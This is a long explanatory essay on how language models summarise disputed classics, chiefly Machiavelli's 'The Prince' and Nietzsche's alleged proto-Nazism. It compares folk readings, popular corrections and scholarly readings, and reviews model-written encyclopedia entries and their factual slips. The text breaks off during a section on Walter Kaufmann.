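# Popular readings of philosophical and literary classics in language model summaries

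## What a folk reading is, and what it means for a model to default to one

Several classics have a popular meaning that specialists dispute. Many people take Niccolò Machiavelli's handbook for rulers, *The Prince* (written around 1513), to teach that the ends justify the means. Many remember the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche as a forerunner of Nazism. People often read Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection as describing a contest that the strong win, and Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken" (1915) as praising people who go their own way.

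Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now write short summaries of all four. A student who asks for one may get the popular meaning, the specialists' objection to it, or a paragraph that mixes them. There is little direct evidence about which of these a model usually gives, and some of it is anecdotal. People also tend to blur the terms they use for the problem.

### Readings and corrections

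A *folk reading* is an account of a text's meaning that is widespread among general readers and that specialists dispute. People can pick one up without reading the text. According to The Paris Review, M. Scott Peck's self-help book *The Road Less Traveled* (1978) has sold more than seven million copies in the United States and Canada. Many of its buyers must have seen Frost's phrase in that title before they read his poem "The Road Not Taken", and some may never have read the poem.

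A *scholarly reading* is an interpretation that specialists defend with evidence from the text and its context. There are usually several conflicting ones, and scholars disagree about Nietzsche's politics, for example.

A *popular correction* is the widely repeated rebuttal of a folk reading, typically some version of "he never said that". 24/7 Tempo's *15 famous quotes everyone gets wrong*, a web list and no authority on Machiavelli, has a standard specimen: the maxim about ends and means "cannot be found anywhere in the book". That is a claim about a sentence. A book can recommend something without containing the slogan for it, and a reader who slides from "the phrase is missing" to "the idea is missing" has learned very little about *The Prince*. (The list does add that Machiavelli's actual arguments are far more complex than the slogan. People who repeat the correction often drop that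 part.)

A model's *default reading* is the one it gives most often when the question does not hint at one. A single answer cannot establish a default, so someone has to ask repeatedly, in several neutral wordings, and count the answers. *Firmness* is how far a reading survives changed wording, contrary evidence or a user's disagreement, and how few qualifications come with it. A model might show only one of these traits, by stating a reading without qualification but dropping it at the first objection, or by hedging every sentence but never changing its position. Neither pattern is evidence of whether the reading is good.

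### Four faults that look alike

Complaints about summaries of classics often lump together errors that call for different evidence.

A misquotation gets the words wrong. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?* reports an example from Ralph Keyes, who writes books about quotations: the baseball manager Leo Durocher said "The nice guys are all over there. In seventh place," which is misquoted as "Nice guys finish last." A misattribution gives the words to the wrong person, as when people credit Darwin with coining "survival of the fittest", which he took from the philosopher Herbert Spencer. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Adewumi, Habib and colleagues, 2025) treats false attribution by models as a limitation in its own right. Readers can settle most disputes about either kind of error in a good library.

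A misreading gives the text a meaning that its own words contradict. A summary that says Frost's traveller chose a road that was plainly less worn contradicts his admission that earlier walkers had worn the two "really about the same". Identifying a misreading takes more argument than checking a quotation, but most of the evidence is still in the text.

The remaining fault is to present a defensible reading as the only one. It is the hardest to catch, since each sentence in the summary may be acceptable on its own. In *Intertextual Intelligence*, Muhimah (2025) asked GPT-4 a standard set of questions about three famous poems, including Frost's, and concluded that ChatGPT "often presents a single, fixed interpretation". Her transcripts show slightly more variety than that. When she asked about Frost's word choice, the answer noted that "sigh" and "difference" leave it unclear whether the outcome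 is good or regrettable. When she asked about links with other poems, the answer treated the closing lines as a straightforward statement that choices form the self. This is one small classroom study of an old model, with no count of repeated answers, but it suggests that questions about technique and theme can bring out different readings of the same poem. This is one reason the definition of a default requires neutral wording.

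A model can avoid misquoting a book and still default to a folk reading of it. For example, it could correctly report that "the end justifies the means" is not in *The Prince*, then summarise the book as if it were.

### What counts as evidence for a reading

Four kinds of evidence come up again and again in arguments about these texts.

- The wording of the text itself, including the parts that a famous extract leaves out.
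- The author's other statements, such as letters, drafts and later books. Nietzsche's letters attack antisemitism, for instance. But authors joke, flatter and change their minds, so a letter cannot simply overrule a book.
- Historical context: what a term meant at the time, whom the author was addressing and what he wanted from them. Machiavelli dedicated *The Prince* to a member of the Medici family, whose return to power in Florence had cost him his post.
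- Reception, the history of how people have read, used and quoted the text since it appeared.

How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on the claim. Reception is poor evidence of what Frost meant in 1915. It is much better evidence on whether Nietzsche was a forerunner of Nazism, because that is partly a claim about influence, and Nazi writers did make use of him. For judging whether his books gave them good grounds to do so, the wording and the letters count for more.

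Specialists who dispute a folk reading may reject it outright, accept part of it, or agree that it is too crude but disagree about what should replace it, so a disputed reading has not necessarily been refuted. In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) distinguish agreeing with an interpretation from judging it to be well supported. Two critics can prefer different readings of a poem while each accepts that the other's accounts for the text, and they can also agree that a third reading fails. A model that calls a folk reading a myth may therefore be overclaiming as badly as one that repeats it without comment.

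### How a model produces a summary

Developers begin by training a network on a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. Over time the network becomes able to continue a sentence about *The Prince* plausibly, because its training text contained many others about it, from study guides and editorials as well as from scholarship and the book itself. The information a model can provide from training alone, without looking anything up, is its *parametric knowledge*.

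*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers, and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This stage can change which reading the model gives, and can certainly change how many qualifications it adds. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that next-token prediction is still the main influence on what models write, and that it reinforces dominant patterns. That argument is about language in general, so claims about how models read a particular book need separate evidence.

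A language model writes its answer one token at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it has just computed. A setting called temperature controls this sampling. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a summary has reached a point where the continuation that leads to the folk reading has probability 0.7 and the one that leads to a scholarly reading has probability 0.3. At temperature 1, the folk reading appears in 70% of answers. At 0.5, it appears in about 84%, since 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the scholarly reading never appears, even though the model still assigns it a probability of 0.3.

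In real summaries, a reading spreads over many words and can begin in many ways. If the folk reading has a dozen possible openings and its rival has only one, the rival's opening may be the most likely first token even though the folk reading is more common overall. A temperature-0 answer is therefore decent but inconclusive evidence of the default reading.

Some products use retrieval, in which software searches for relevant pages and gives them to the model, which then writes from both those pages and memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would prevent folk readings. It compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from memory with summaries they wrote from the full text. The full-text summaries were generally better, but for *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and a few others, the summaries from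 memory were better in many of the set-ups. One obvious possibility is that a model can draw on the large amount of commentary about such books. If so, it also picks up the reading that the commentary favours.

Retrieval also tends to supply fragments. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a distribution contract that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names on an attached list. A model answered a question about the distributor's duties wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. The same problem arises with classics. Darwin says in the *Origin of Species* that he uses "struggle for existence" in a large and metaphorical sense, but a paragraph retrieved from elsewhere in the book will not include that notice.

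### LLMpedia and its limits

LLMpedia, a research project, is the most convenient collection of model-written reference text. Anyone can look up its encyclopedia articles on the project's site, which lists 1,009,139 by GPT-5-mini, 120,127 by DeepSeek V3.2 and 120,196 by Llama 3.3-70B. The models wrote from memory alone, without retrieval, so an entry on Nietzsche or *The Prince* reflects the model's training and instructions.

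The instructions matter a good deal. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) started each model with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and had it write an article full of links. After filtering, the links became the subjects of further articles, and so on. For each subject, the model first listed suitable section headings, then wrote the article under exactly those headings. They prompted the model to write as "an elite encyclopedia writer" and aim for about 716 words, Wikipedia's average, with a lead of two to four sentences and, for famous subjects, 50 to 100 distinct links to proper names. With the default persona, they also told it to use a neutral, evidence-based register and acknowledge uncertainty where it exists.

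Because the model was instructed to acknowledge uncertainty, an entry that gives a folk reading without qualification is stronger evidence that the model defaults to it. When an entry does mention a scholarly dispute, the instruction may be part of the reason, and a chatbot might not mention the dispute in reply to a casual question. The requirement to include so many proper names probably also makes the entries focus more on people and institutions and less on a book's argument.

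In a small experiment, Saeed and Razniewski had language models write about contested historical topics under a neutral, a left-leaning and a conservative persona. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 content tokens than the conservative ones. For any given model and topic, factual precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas. Instructions can therefore change an article's emphasis a lot while its checkable facts stay about as accurate, and the choice between readings of a classic is very often a matter of emphasis.

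For the same reason, the project's fact-checking is little help in judging interpretations. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checkers found that 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% had too little evidence to judge. But the procedure extracts at most ten claims per article and instructs the checking model to avoid opinion, so a claim like "The poem celebrates nonconformity" might never be checked. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), the companion paper that presents the browsable site, Saeed and Razniewski state that they do not measure neutrality, completeness or omission.

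The general encyclopedia also has only one text per subject from each model, generated at temperature 0, so it doesn't show how a model's answers vary. The researchers warn that a fact's absence from an entry does not show that the model lacks it, and the same is true of a scholarly reading. Encyclopedia entries also follow conventions, with a standard lead and often a section on legacy, and a model may give a different account to someone who wants a three-sentence summary before a seminar.

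The models are also dated. The runs took place from January to March 2026, and the researchers chose GPT-5-mini partly because it was cheap. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* already uses GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra. It is also unclear which DeepSeek model wrote the entries. The site and the companion paper name V3.2, while the main paper names the older V3-0324. The entries are still good evidence of what three particular models wrote once, under a known prompt.

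### The missing study

Hershcovich and colleagues ask whether models repeatedly favor familiar or dominant readings, which they say "needs separate testing". As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test, which would mean asking current models about a set of disputed classics many times and sorting the answers by which reading they give.

Of the related work, *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, comes closest to a direct result. It found that models repeatedly offered a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the prompt's wording, and missed deliberate alterations to well-known passages. But failing to notice an altered line is different from favouring one side of a scholarly dispute. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing what models pick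 out in a text with what people mark while reading. If that pattern extends to interpretation, three LLMpedia entries that agree about Machiavelli are much weaker evidence for a reading than three independent opinions would be.

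## Machiavelli and "the ends justify the means"

The maxim does not appear in the Italian text of *The Prince*. The closest Machiavelli comes is a clause in chapter 18, *si guarda al fine*, which literally means that people look to the end, or outcome. Translators render the clause differently. W. K. Marriott's version, reprinted in Toronto Metropolitan University's *The Prince*, has "one judges by the result", and Luigi Ricci's has "the end is everything". Burch's *Ethics* quotes a version that reads "the end justifies the means". The rest of that passage follows Ricci so closely that it is probably a revision of his translation.

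So some English readers have found the sentence in the book. But the French news site Mediapart claims, in an article setting out the popular correction, that the five words appear in no translation.

### Chapter 18: breaking promises to keep a state

Chapter 18 is about whether rulers should keep their word. Machiavelli grants that honesty is admirable, but says the princes who did great things in his own time cared little about it. A prince must know how to fight by law, as men do, and by force, as animals do. He should imitate both the fox, which recognises traps, and the lion, which frightens wolves. A wise ruler therefore should not keep a promise when doing so would hurt him and his reasons for making it no longer apply. Machiavelli says this would be bad advice if people were good, but because they are bad and would break their promises to the prince, he need not keep his to them.

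Machiavelli plainly recommends that rulers, especially new ones, act against good faith, humanity and religion when they must to hold on to the state. He limits this advice by saying that a prince should stay with what is good when he can and do evil only when he must. In chapter 19, he also warns princes not to take their subjects' property or women. His reason is entirely practical, since taking them breeds hatred and a hated prince has to fear conspiracies. He adds that a prince who avoids hatred and contempt has nothing to fear from his other vices.

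The famous clause comes near the end of chapter 18, where Machiavelli explains why a prince can get away with only seeming virtuous. Most people see their ruler from a distance, and the few who know him don't dare contradict the majority. No higher court can judge a prince, so people judge him by results. If he wins and keeps his state, everyone will call his methods honourable, because "the vulgar" are always taken in by appearances and results. This is a prediction about public opinion. It would be odd to treat it as Machiavelli's own moral standard, since he attributes it to people he considers easily fooled, although he does tell the prince about their gullibility so that the prince can use it.

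People who read Machiavelli in Italian also turn his prediction into a principle. A 2010 school text from the Italian publisher Zanichelli says the chapter closes with the thesis that winning and keeping the state justifies means that common morality condemns. The introduction to an Italian electronic edition on a student server at the Politecnico di Torino says the prince must look only to the end in his actions. In Machiavelli's sentence, people in general look to the end when they judge a prince.

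### Agathocles and Romulus

In chapter 8, Machiavelli discusses Agathocles, a potter's son who took power in ancient Syracuse by calling the senators and richest citizens to a meeting, where his soldiers killed them. Agathocles then ruled securely for years. Machiavelli explains this by distinguishing cruelty used well from cruelty used badly. A ruler uses cruelty well, if one can speak well of evil, when he commits it all at once because his safety requires it, then stops and does what he can for his subjects. Cruelty that starts small and keeps growing is used badly.

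Machiavelli refuses Agathocles full praise even though he succeeded. Killing fellow citizens and betraying friends can win a man power, he writes, but not glory. *The Prince* therefore contains at least one clear case in which success does not settle how we should judge the person. *The whipping boy Machiavelli*, a combative University of Sydney blog post, cites Agathocles as proof that the maxim is not even a fair summary of Machiavelli's teaching. The same chapter weakens that argument, because in it Machiavelli also advises anyone seizing a state to work out which injuries he needs to inflict and to inflict them all at once.

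The best evidence for the folk reading is in a different book, the *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli's longer work on republics. In book I, chapter 9, he defends Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, who killed his brother Remus and consented to the death of his co-ruler, Titus Tatius. Christian Detmold's translation, which Fordham University reprints as *Founding a Republic*, reads "when the act accuses him, the result should excuse him". Ninian Hill Thomson's translation, in Standard Ebooks' *That to give new institutions to a commonwealth*, is even closer to the maxim: when the end is good, "it will always excuse the means". Machiavelli's word is *effetto*, "effect", so Detmold's translation is more literal.

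Machiavelli limits this excuse to people who found a state or rebuild its institutions from scratch, a job he thinks one person has to do alone. The founder must act for the common good, and he should not leave his absolute power to an heir, who might use it badly. As evidence of Romulus's motives, Machiavelli points out that Romulus set up a senate immediately afterwards and kept only the command of the army in war and the right to convene the senate.

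Machiavelli also seems to give some credit for a good aim even without a good result. He calls the plans of the Spartan king Cleomenes just and praiseworthy, although Cleomenes killed the city's chief magistrates to carry them out and then lost to the Macedonians before Sparta could benefit.

Mediapart, drawing on the historian Patrick Boucheron, takes the Romulus passage to mean that other people excuse the crime once it has worked. That reading fits chapter 18 of *The Prince* much better than the Romulus chapter. In the Romulus chapter, the wise, rather than the vulgar, refuse to blame the founder, and Machiavelli concludes in his own voice that Romulus deserves to be excused.

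None of these passages goes as far as the general maxim, which would let anybody use any means for a good enough end. Machiavelli is writing about what rulers and founders need to do to create or keep a state. He also still calls the acts evil, which is why they need an excuse. But within those limits he excuses a great deal, including the murder of a brother.

### How the slogan stuck

Chapter 18 has offended readers more than anything else Machiavelli wrote, according to L. A. Burd, an editor of the Italian text whom Marriott quotes in his notes. Some of the most influential early attacks on Machiavelli had urgent political motives. Innocent Gentillet, a French Protestant lawyer, published his *Anti-Machiavel* in 1576, four years after Catholics massacred Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day. Many Protestants blamed the queen mother, Catherine de' Medici, for the massacre, and Machiavelli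 had dedicated *The Prince* to her father. Gentillet took maxims from Machiavelli's books and refuted them one at a time, a method that tends to omit any conditions attached to them.

English audiences met Machiavelli as a villain in the theatre. Christopher Marlowe's *The Jew of Malta* (around 1590) opens with a speech by a character called Machevill, who dismisses religion as a toy. In Shakespeare's *Henry VI, Part 3*, the future Richard III boasts that he could give the murderous Machiavel lessons. For decades, the stage villain was much easier to find in English than *The Prince*, which was not printed in English translation until 1640.

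Marriott's notes also contain an example of how a maxim forms. The seventeenth-century preacher Robert South told his congregation that Machiavelli had laid down a "master rule" that the show of religion helps a politician, while the reality harms him. Machiavelli wrote that it is harmful to have the virtues and *always* to observe them. By leaving out "always", South also left out the advice to be good when possible.

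The modern folk reading often goes further than its sources. HISTORY.com's *Machiavelli* (2018) says he believed that the ends "always" justify the means, however cruel. getAbstract, which sells book summaries, opens by calling the maxim the principle underlying *The Prince*, then adds that Machiavelli does not champion unlimited violence. The Sydney post quotes a 2009 psychology handbook in which Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus sum up his advice with the maxim and describe him as chief political adviser to the Medici. But the Medici had dismissed him, then imprisoned and tortured him on suspicion of conspiracy. Mediapart makes much the same mistake while correcting the folk reading, calling the Medici his employers when he wrote the book.

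The correction also has a long history. In the preface to Machiavelli's *The Prince* (1909), Ricci was already complaining that people who profited from Machiavelli's wisdom had wilfully misinterpreted him.

People who repeat the correction often look for an older source of the phrase and find Ovid's *exitus acta probat*, "the outcome justifies the deeds". Wiktionary's *the end justifies the means* points out that the context probably gives Ovid's line the opposite meaning. The speaker, a woman whose lover has abandoned her, goes on to wish failure on anyone who judges actions by their outcome.

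### What scholars make of him

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli*, scholars disagree about almost every part of his philosophy, including whether he was sincere. The main positions differ on whether he recommended evil and, if so, on what terms.

Leo Strauss, a political philosopher, called Machiavelli a "teacher of evil" in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli*, he did so because Machiavelli advises leaders to prefer cruelty, fear and deception to justice and mercy. This is the scholarly reading closest to the popular one, and its best evidence is the advice Machiavelli gives in his own voice in *The Prince*. The historian Quentin Skinner cites another part of that advice, that a ruler should do good if he can and evil only if he must, and concludes that Machiavelli prefers ordinary morality when other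 things are equal and treats wrongdoing as a last resort. I doubt the text can entirely rule out either emphasis, because how wicked the advice is depends on how often a prince "must" do evil, and Machiavelli seems to think it is often.

Skinner and Maurizio Viroli are also among the scholars who treat Machiavelli's republicanism as the key to his thought. Their evidence comes mostly from the *Discourses*, where Machiavelli argues that the people judge better than a prince does, and that conflict between nobles and commoners kept Rome free. His fourteen years of service to the Florentine republic also fit this view. On this reading, the end that matters most is a community's liberty rather than a tyrant's convenience. The means can still be violent, as the example of Romulus shows.

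Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought the argument about ends and means rested on a mistake. He thought Machiavelli saw two complete moralities that nobody can fully combine: a Christian one that prizes humility and mercy, and a pagan one that prizes courage, strength and public spirit. A ruler who kills for the state is then living by the second morality rather than suspending morality for the sake of politics. Berlin could point to the *Discourses*, where Machiavelli complains that Christianity has weakened people for civic life and, in another chapter, advises anyone who shrinks from a new ruler's cruel methods to stay a private citizen. But Machiavelli keeps using the ordinary word "evil" for what his prince does, which fits the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce's reading better. Berlin's survey in The New York Review of Books describes Croce's Machiavelli as an "anguished humanist"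 who laments that politics requires wicked acts.

Other readers doubt that Machiavelli meant the advice. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that *The Prince* exposes princes to the people while pretending to instruct them. Garrett Mattingly read it as satire, and Mary Dietz as a trap whose advice, such as arming the people, would ruin any Medici who followed it. The Christian Science Monitor finds the satirical reading plausible because Medici agents had tortured Machiavelli and he later wrote biting comedies. But in December 1513 he told his friend Francesco Vettori about the book in a private letter, where he had little reason to keep up a joke, and said he hoped the Medici would give him work. He also defends Romulus in the *Discourses*, which he did not write for a prince.

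The popular correction that Machiavelli never wrote "the ends justify the means" is right about his words but settles very little about his doctrine. Shmoop's *The Prince Quotes*, a student guide, for example, denies the quotation but grants that the sentiment is similar. The Sydney post goes too far in claiming that Machiavelli described ruthless practices without recommending them, since he repeatedly says in Chapter 18 what a prince *ought* to do.

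### What models wrote

The earliest model text here is a short ChatGPT essay that the military historian Martin van Creveld reproduced on his website. His post is undated, but he presents the system as a novelty, so the essay probably dates from the months after ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. It is evidence only about an early system. ChatGPT wrote that Machiavelli wanted rulers to do whatever was necessary to keep power, and that this idea "became known as" the ends justifying the means. This is not strictly a misquotation. The essay also mentions a debate over whether Machiavelli's ideas are immoral or necessary, but both sides accept the popular reading.

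ChatGPT also supplied a "famous quote" about the first rule of a prince, without a source. The quote looks like a loose paraphrase of Machiavelli's advice that a prince must learn how not to be good. Van Creveld, who had taught Machiavelli from the original works, called the essay "not half bad" and did not comment on the quote.

Models wrote the more recent LLMpedia entries from memory under an encyclopedia prompt. In the entry on *The Prince*, DeepSeek V3.2 listed "the ends justify the means" as advice from key chapters, along with the advice that it is better to be feared than loved. Further down, it reported that some readers see the book as satire or as a republican critique of the Medici. The entry therefore presents the folk reading as part of the book's contents and the scholarly dispute as later commentary. DeepSeek got the basic facts right, including the date of 1513 and the dedication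 to Lorenzo de' Medici, Duke of Urbino.

GPT-5-mini did nearly the reverse in LLMpedia's *Machiavelli's The Prince*, leaving out the maxim and reporting a debate over whether Machiavelli endorses amorality or simply diagnoses power politics. It named Berlin, Skinner and Viroli, and mentioned the satirical reading. This is a decent account of the dispute, but the article gave the dedicatee as Lorenzo the Magnificent, who had died in 1492, some two decades before Machiavelli wrote the book. It listed Vittorio Emanuele II, born in 1820, among the examples Machiavelli uses to discuss cruelty and mercy, with a puzzling note that interpreters invoked him later. It also said the book reflected reactions to the Sack of Rome in 1527.

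The mistake about Lorenzo may come from the courtesy title "Magnificent". The contents list of Ricci's translation heads the dedication "to Lorenzo the Magnificent", which modern readers naturally take to mean the more famous grandfather. In a separate LLMpedia entry, *Niccolò Machiavelli*, GPT-5-mini named the dedicatee as Lorenzo di Piero de' Medici, which fits both men because each had a father called Piero. The king is harder to explain, though the prompt's demand for dozens of proper names probably contributed.

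In LLMpedia's entry on *The Constant Prince*, GPT-5-mini wrongly described the work as a short political tale by Machiavelli. It is a play by the Spanish dramatist Pedro Calderón de la Barca. GPT-5-mini had reached the title through an entry on the theatre director Jerzy Grotowski, who staged the play.

Llama 3.3-70B's biography, also titled *Niccolò Machiavelli* in LLMpedia, mostly avoids the question. It credits him with "realism" and the view that leaders must take bold actions to achieve their goals. It associates Machiavellianism with "cunning and deceit" but does not include the maxim. It mentions that *The Prince* has been widely debated without explaining what scholars disagree about. The entry also makes him a close friend of Lorenzo de' Medici, which is implausible whether it means Lorenzo the Magnificent or his grandson of the same name.

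These are single texts, so they cannot establish any model's default reading. They show that a model's handling of interpretation is a poor guide to its factual accuracy. GPT-5-mini's entry included a careful paragraph on the scholars but also the wrong Lorenzo and a nineteenth-century king. DeepSeek's entry had the right dates but presented the maxim as Machiavelli's advice. All of these models came out before 2026, and comparable texts on Machiavelli from newer models do not seem to be public.

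## Nietzsche as a forerunner of Nazism

The popular reading of Nietzsche is harder to check than that of Machiavelli because it does not rest on a single sentence. Calling him a forerunner of Nazism may mean that the Nazis used him, that he held some of their beliefs, or that he would have supported them. The Nazis certainly used him. It is much harder to show that he shared their beliefs, and nobody can know whether he would have supported them. He died in 1900, twenty years before the Nazi party took its name, and his working life had ended with a mental collapse in January 1889.

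### Blond beasts and ruling castes

The notorious "blond beast" comes from the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), available in an old translation as Standard Ebooks' *First Essay*. In it, Nietzsche tries to explain where moral words came from. He claims that aristocrats first used "good" for themselves and "bad" for the common people they looked down on. The people they ruled could not fight back, so they took revenge in their imagination by calling the aristocrats "evil" and their own weakness "good". Nietzsche calls this reversal the slave revolt in morals, and says the Jews began it and Christianity carried it to victory.

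Nietzsche says that nobles treat one another with consideration but murder, burn and rape like beasts of prey when they are among strangers. He uses the image of the blond beast for this. His examples are the Roman, Arab, German and Japanese nobilities, Homer's heroes and the Vikings, so the beast cannot simply be a German. In his review *Nietzsche's Hatred of "Jew Hatred"* (2015), the philosopher Brian Leiter interprets the beast as a metaphorical lion. Nietzsche also remarks that the Germans of his own day have almost nothing in common with the ancient ones. But he does admire the beast. He grants that people are right to fear it, and says he would much rather fear something admirable than live among the stunted and resentful.

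Nietzsche's remarks about race are harder to explain away. He links the Latin word for "bad" to the dark hair of the people whom blond Aryan conquerors found in Italy. He then asks whether democracy and socialism are a return of Europe's older subject peoples, and whether the Aryan "master race" is declining physically. Leiter correctly points out that, of Nietzsche's word histories, only the Latin and Gaelic ones connect nobility with Aryan features, but the speculation about modern Europe goes well beyond word histories. Later in the essay, Nietzsche says that the descendants of slaves, and especially of the pre-Aryan population, represent the decline of humanity.

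In the last chapter of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), which contains the remarks on rank, Nietzsche writes that every improvement in the human type has been the work of an aristocratic society, and always will be. He says such a society needs slavery "in some form or other", and that a healthy aristocracy accepts with a good conscience that a great many people must become slaves and instruments for its sake. He also describes an ancient Greek city, or Venice, as a device for breeding a hard and uniform type of person through strict control of education and marriage. These passages are about class more than nation, and they do not mention Jews. Still, a Nazi looking for hierarchy, breeding and contempt for the weak could find all three in books that Nietzsche published himself.

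### What he wrote about Jews and Germans

Nietzsche's defenders most often cite section 251 of *Beyond Good and Evil*. There he lists antisemitism among the follies of the Germans of his day, next to hatred of the French and the Poles, and admits that he was once infected with it himself. He calls the Jews the strongest, toughest and purest race in Europe, and says they could dominate the continent if they wanted to, but want to be at home in it. He concludes that Europeans should meet them halfway, and that it might be useful to expel the "anti-Semitic bawlers".

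The same section includes the cry "Let no more Jews come in!" Robert Holub, a professor of German, thinks Nietzsche endorses the German wish to keep Jews out. Leiter, who was reviewing Holub's book *Nietzsche's Jewish Problem*, reads the passage as mockery of the Germans, and he has the better case. Nietzsche attributes the cry to the instinct of a people so feeble that a stronger race could wipe it out, and he then recommends assimilation. But he also says that one must listen to this instinct and act on it. He suggests that Prussian officers might benefit from acquiring a Jewish "genius for money and patience", a stereotype, though he means it as praise. The section is the best passage against the folk reading, but it ends with a theme that supports that reading, the breeding of a new ruling caste for Europe, which Nietzsche calls his serious topic.

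Nietzsche's view of German nationalism is much less open to dispute. He treats patriotism as a relapse that "good Europeans" get over in a few hours. He blames the "nationality-craze" for hiding the signs that Europe wants to become one. He also calls the Germans an extraordinary mixture of races, perhaps mainly pre-Aryan, which conflicts with the idea of German racial purity.

His letters are just as hostile to organised antisemitism. In March 1887, he returned some issues of an antisemitic newsletter to its publisher, Theodor Fritsch, and asked him not to send any more. In January 1889, he told his friend Franz Overbeck that he was having all the antisemites shot, according to a reader's comment under Jewish Review of Books' *Twilight of the Anti-Semites*. He was losing his sanity by then, so the letter shows how he felt more than what he had carefully concluded. Holub suspects that much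 of the hostility was personal, since Nietzsche's publisher and brother-in-law were both political antisemites, but accepts that he was "violently antagonistic" to the movement.

Nietzsche's break with the composer Richard Wagner, a fierce antisemite, is weaker evidence that he opposed antisemitism than people tend to assume. During their friendship, Nietzsche drafted a lecture attacking the "Jewish press", and Wagner's wife Cosima, herself an antisemite, advised him to be less direct. Jewish Review of Books reports Holub's view that the break in 1876 had nothing to do with Jews. Nietzsche had become interested in French culture, which annoyed Wagner, and he despised the Christian themes of Wagner's opera *Parsifal*. Leiter agrees that antisemitism was not the main cause. In *Nietzsche contra Wagner*, Nietzsche did name antisemitism among the things to which Wagner had sunk, but he put that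 book together at the end of 1888, twelve years after the break.

### His sister and *The Will to Power*

The popular correction usually adds that the folk reading arose because Nietzsche's sister falsified his work. Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche had married Bernhard Förster, an organiser of political antisemites. After her husband died and her brother collapsed, she took charge of her brother's care and papers. In 1901, she published *The Will to Power*, which the publisher of Diethe's biography *Nietzsche's Sister and the Will to Power* (2003) describes as a hasty compilation of writings Nietzsche had never intended for print. He had planned a book with that title but abandoned it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Thus Spake Elisabeth*, she claimed that the compilation represented his true philosophical system.

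The Washington Examiner says Nietzsche's sister also invented letters, claimed in 1914 that her brother would have been the fatherland's most vigorous supporter, and mixed with Hitler in the early 1930s. Nietzsche had written that even hearing the German national anthem made him feel ill. History News Network's *'Criminal' manipulation of Nietzsche by sister to make him look anti-Semitic* reports that the scholar Christian Niemeyer called her forgeries "criminally scandalous". The London Review of Books' *Nietzsche’s Sister and the Will to Power* is as blunt as the popular reading it corrects, saying that she turned her brother's work into a "Nazi cookbook".

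Holub has disputed this account since at least *The Elisabeth Legend* (2002), and in *Placing Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche in the Crosshairs*, he calls it a "hasty assumption". He accepts that Elisabeth tampered with texts, but thinks she falsified letters mainly to make it look as if she had stayed close to her brother in the 1880s. Most of the passages she cut from his books insulted Jesus, Christianity or the Prussian monarchy, so she was probably protecting his reputation with respectable readers. Holub also argues that Friedrich corrupted Elisabeth, reversing the usual story. According to Cathey's (2016) summary of the evidence in *Nietzsche's Jewish Problem*, Friedrich introduced her to antisemitism and brought her into Wagner's circle, where she met her future husband.

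Leiter attacks most of Holub's book but finds this part persuasive. Benjamin Silver, who reviewed the book for the Jewish Review of Books, is less sure. Holub admits that Elisabeth cut a paragraph in which Nietzsche blamed antisemites for his failure with the critics. Whatever her motive, this removed evidence that he disliked antisemites.

His sister's editing can explain some of what later readers made of Nietzsche's notes and letters, but not the passages on slavery, the blond beast and the decline of the Aryans. He wrote those himself and published them in *Beyond Good and Evil* and the *Genealogy* while he was still sane.

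Leiter thinks the Nazis' own interpreters did far more harm than Nietzsche's sister Elisabeth, above all Alfred Baeumler, a philosopher who was the regime's main liaison with the universities. Before the Nazis took power, Nietzsche had admirers on the left, who liked his contempt for middle-class institutions, and among early Zionists such as Theodor Herzl and Martin Buber. Some right-wing commentators admitted that Nietzsche was no antisemite. Baeumler explained away Nietzsche's insults to the Germans as applying only to Germany under Bismarck, and his praise of the Jews as a rhetorical device for goading Germans to greatness. The Nazi state then suppressed rival interpretations. Baeumler's arguments are decent evidence against the folk reading, since he would hardly have needed them if Nietzsche had written what the party wanted.

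### Kaufmann and his critics

The American philosopher Walter Kaufmann, a Jewish émigré from Germany, did more than anyone else to restore Nietzsche's reputation in English. In *Nietzsche: Philosopher, Psychologist, Antichrist* (1950), he stressed Nietzsche's attacks on antisemitism and nationalism, and interpreted the will to power chiefly as a drive to master oneself. He read the *Übermensch*, or "overman", as a person who has ordered his own passions rather than a member of a superior race. Kaufmann also blamed Elisabeth, who in his account recreated her brother's works in her own image, as Hexham (2020) puts it in *Book Review*.

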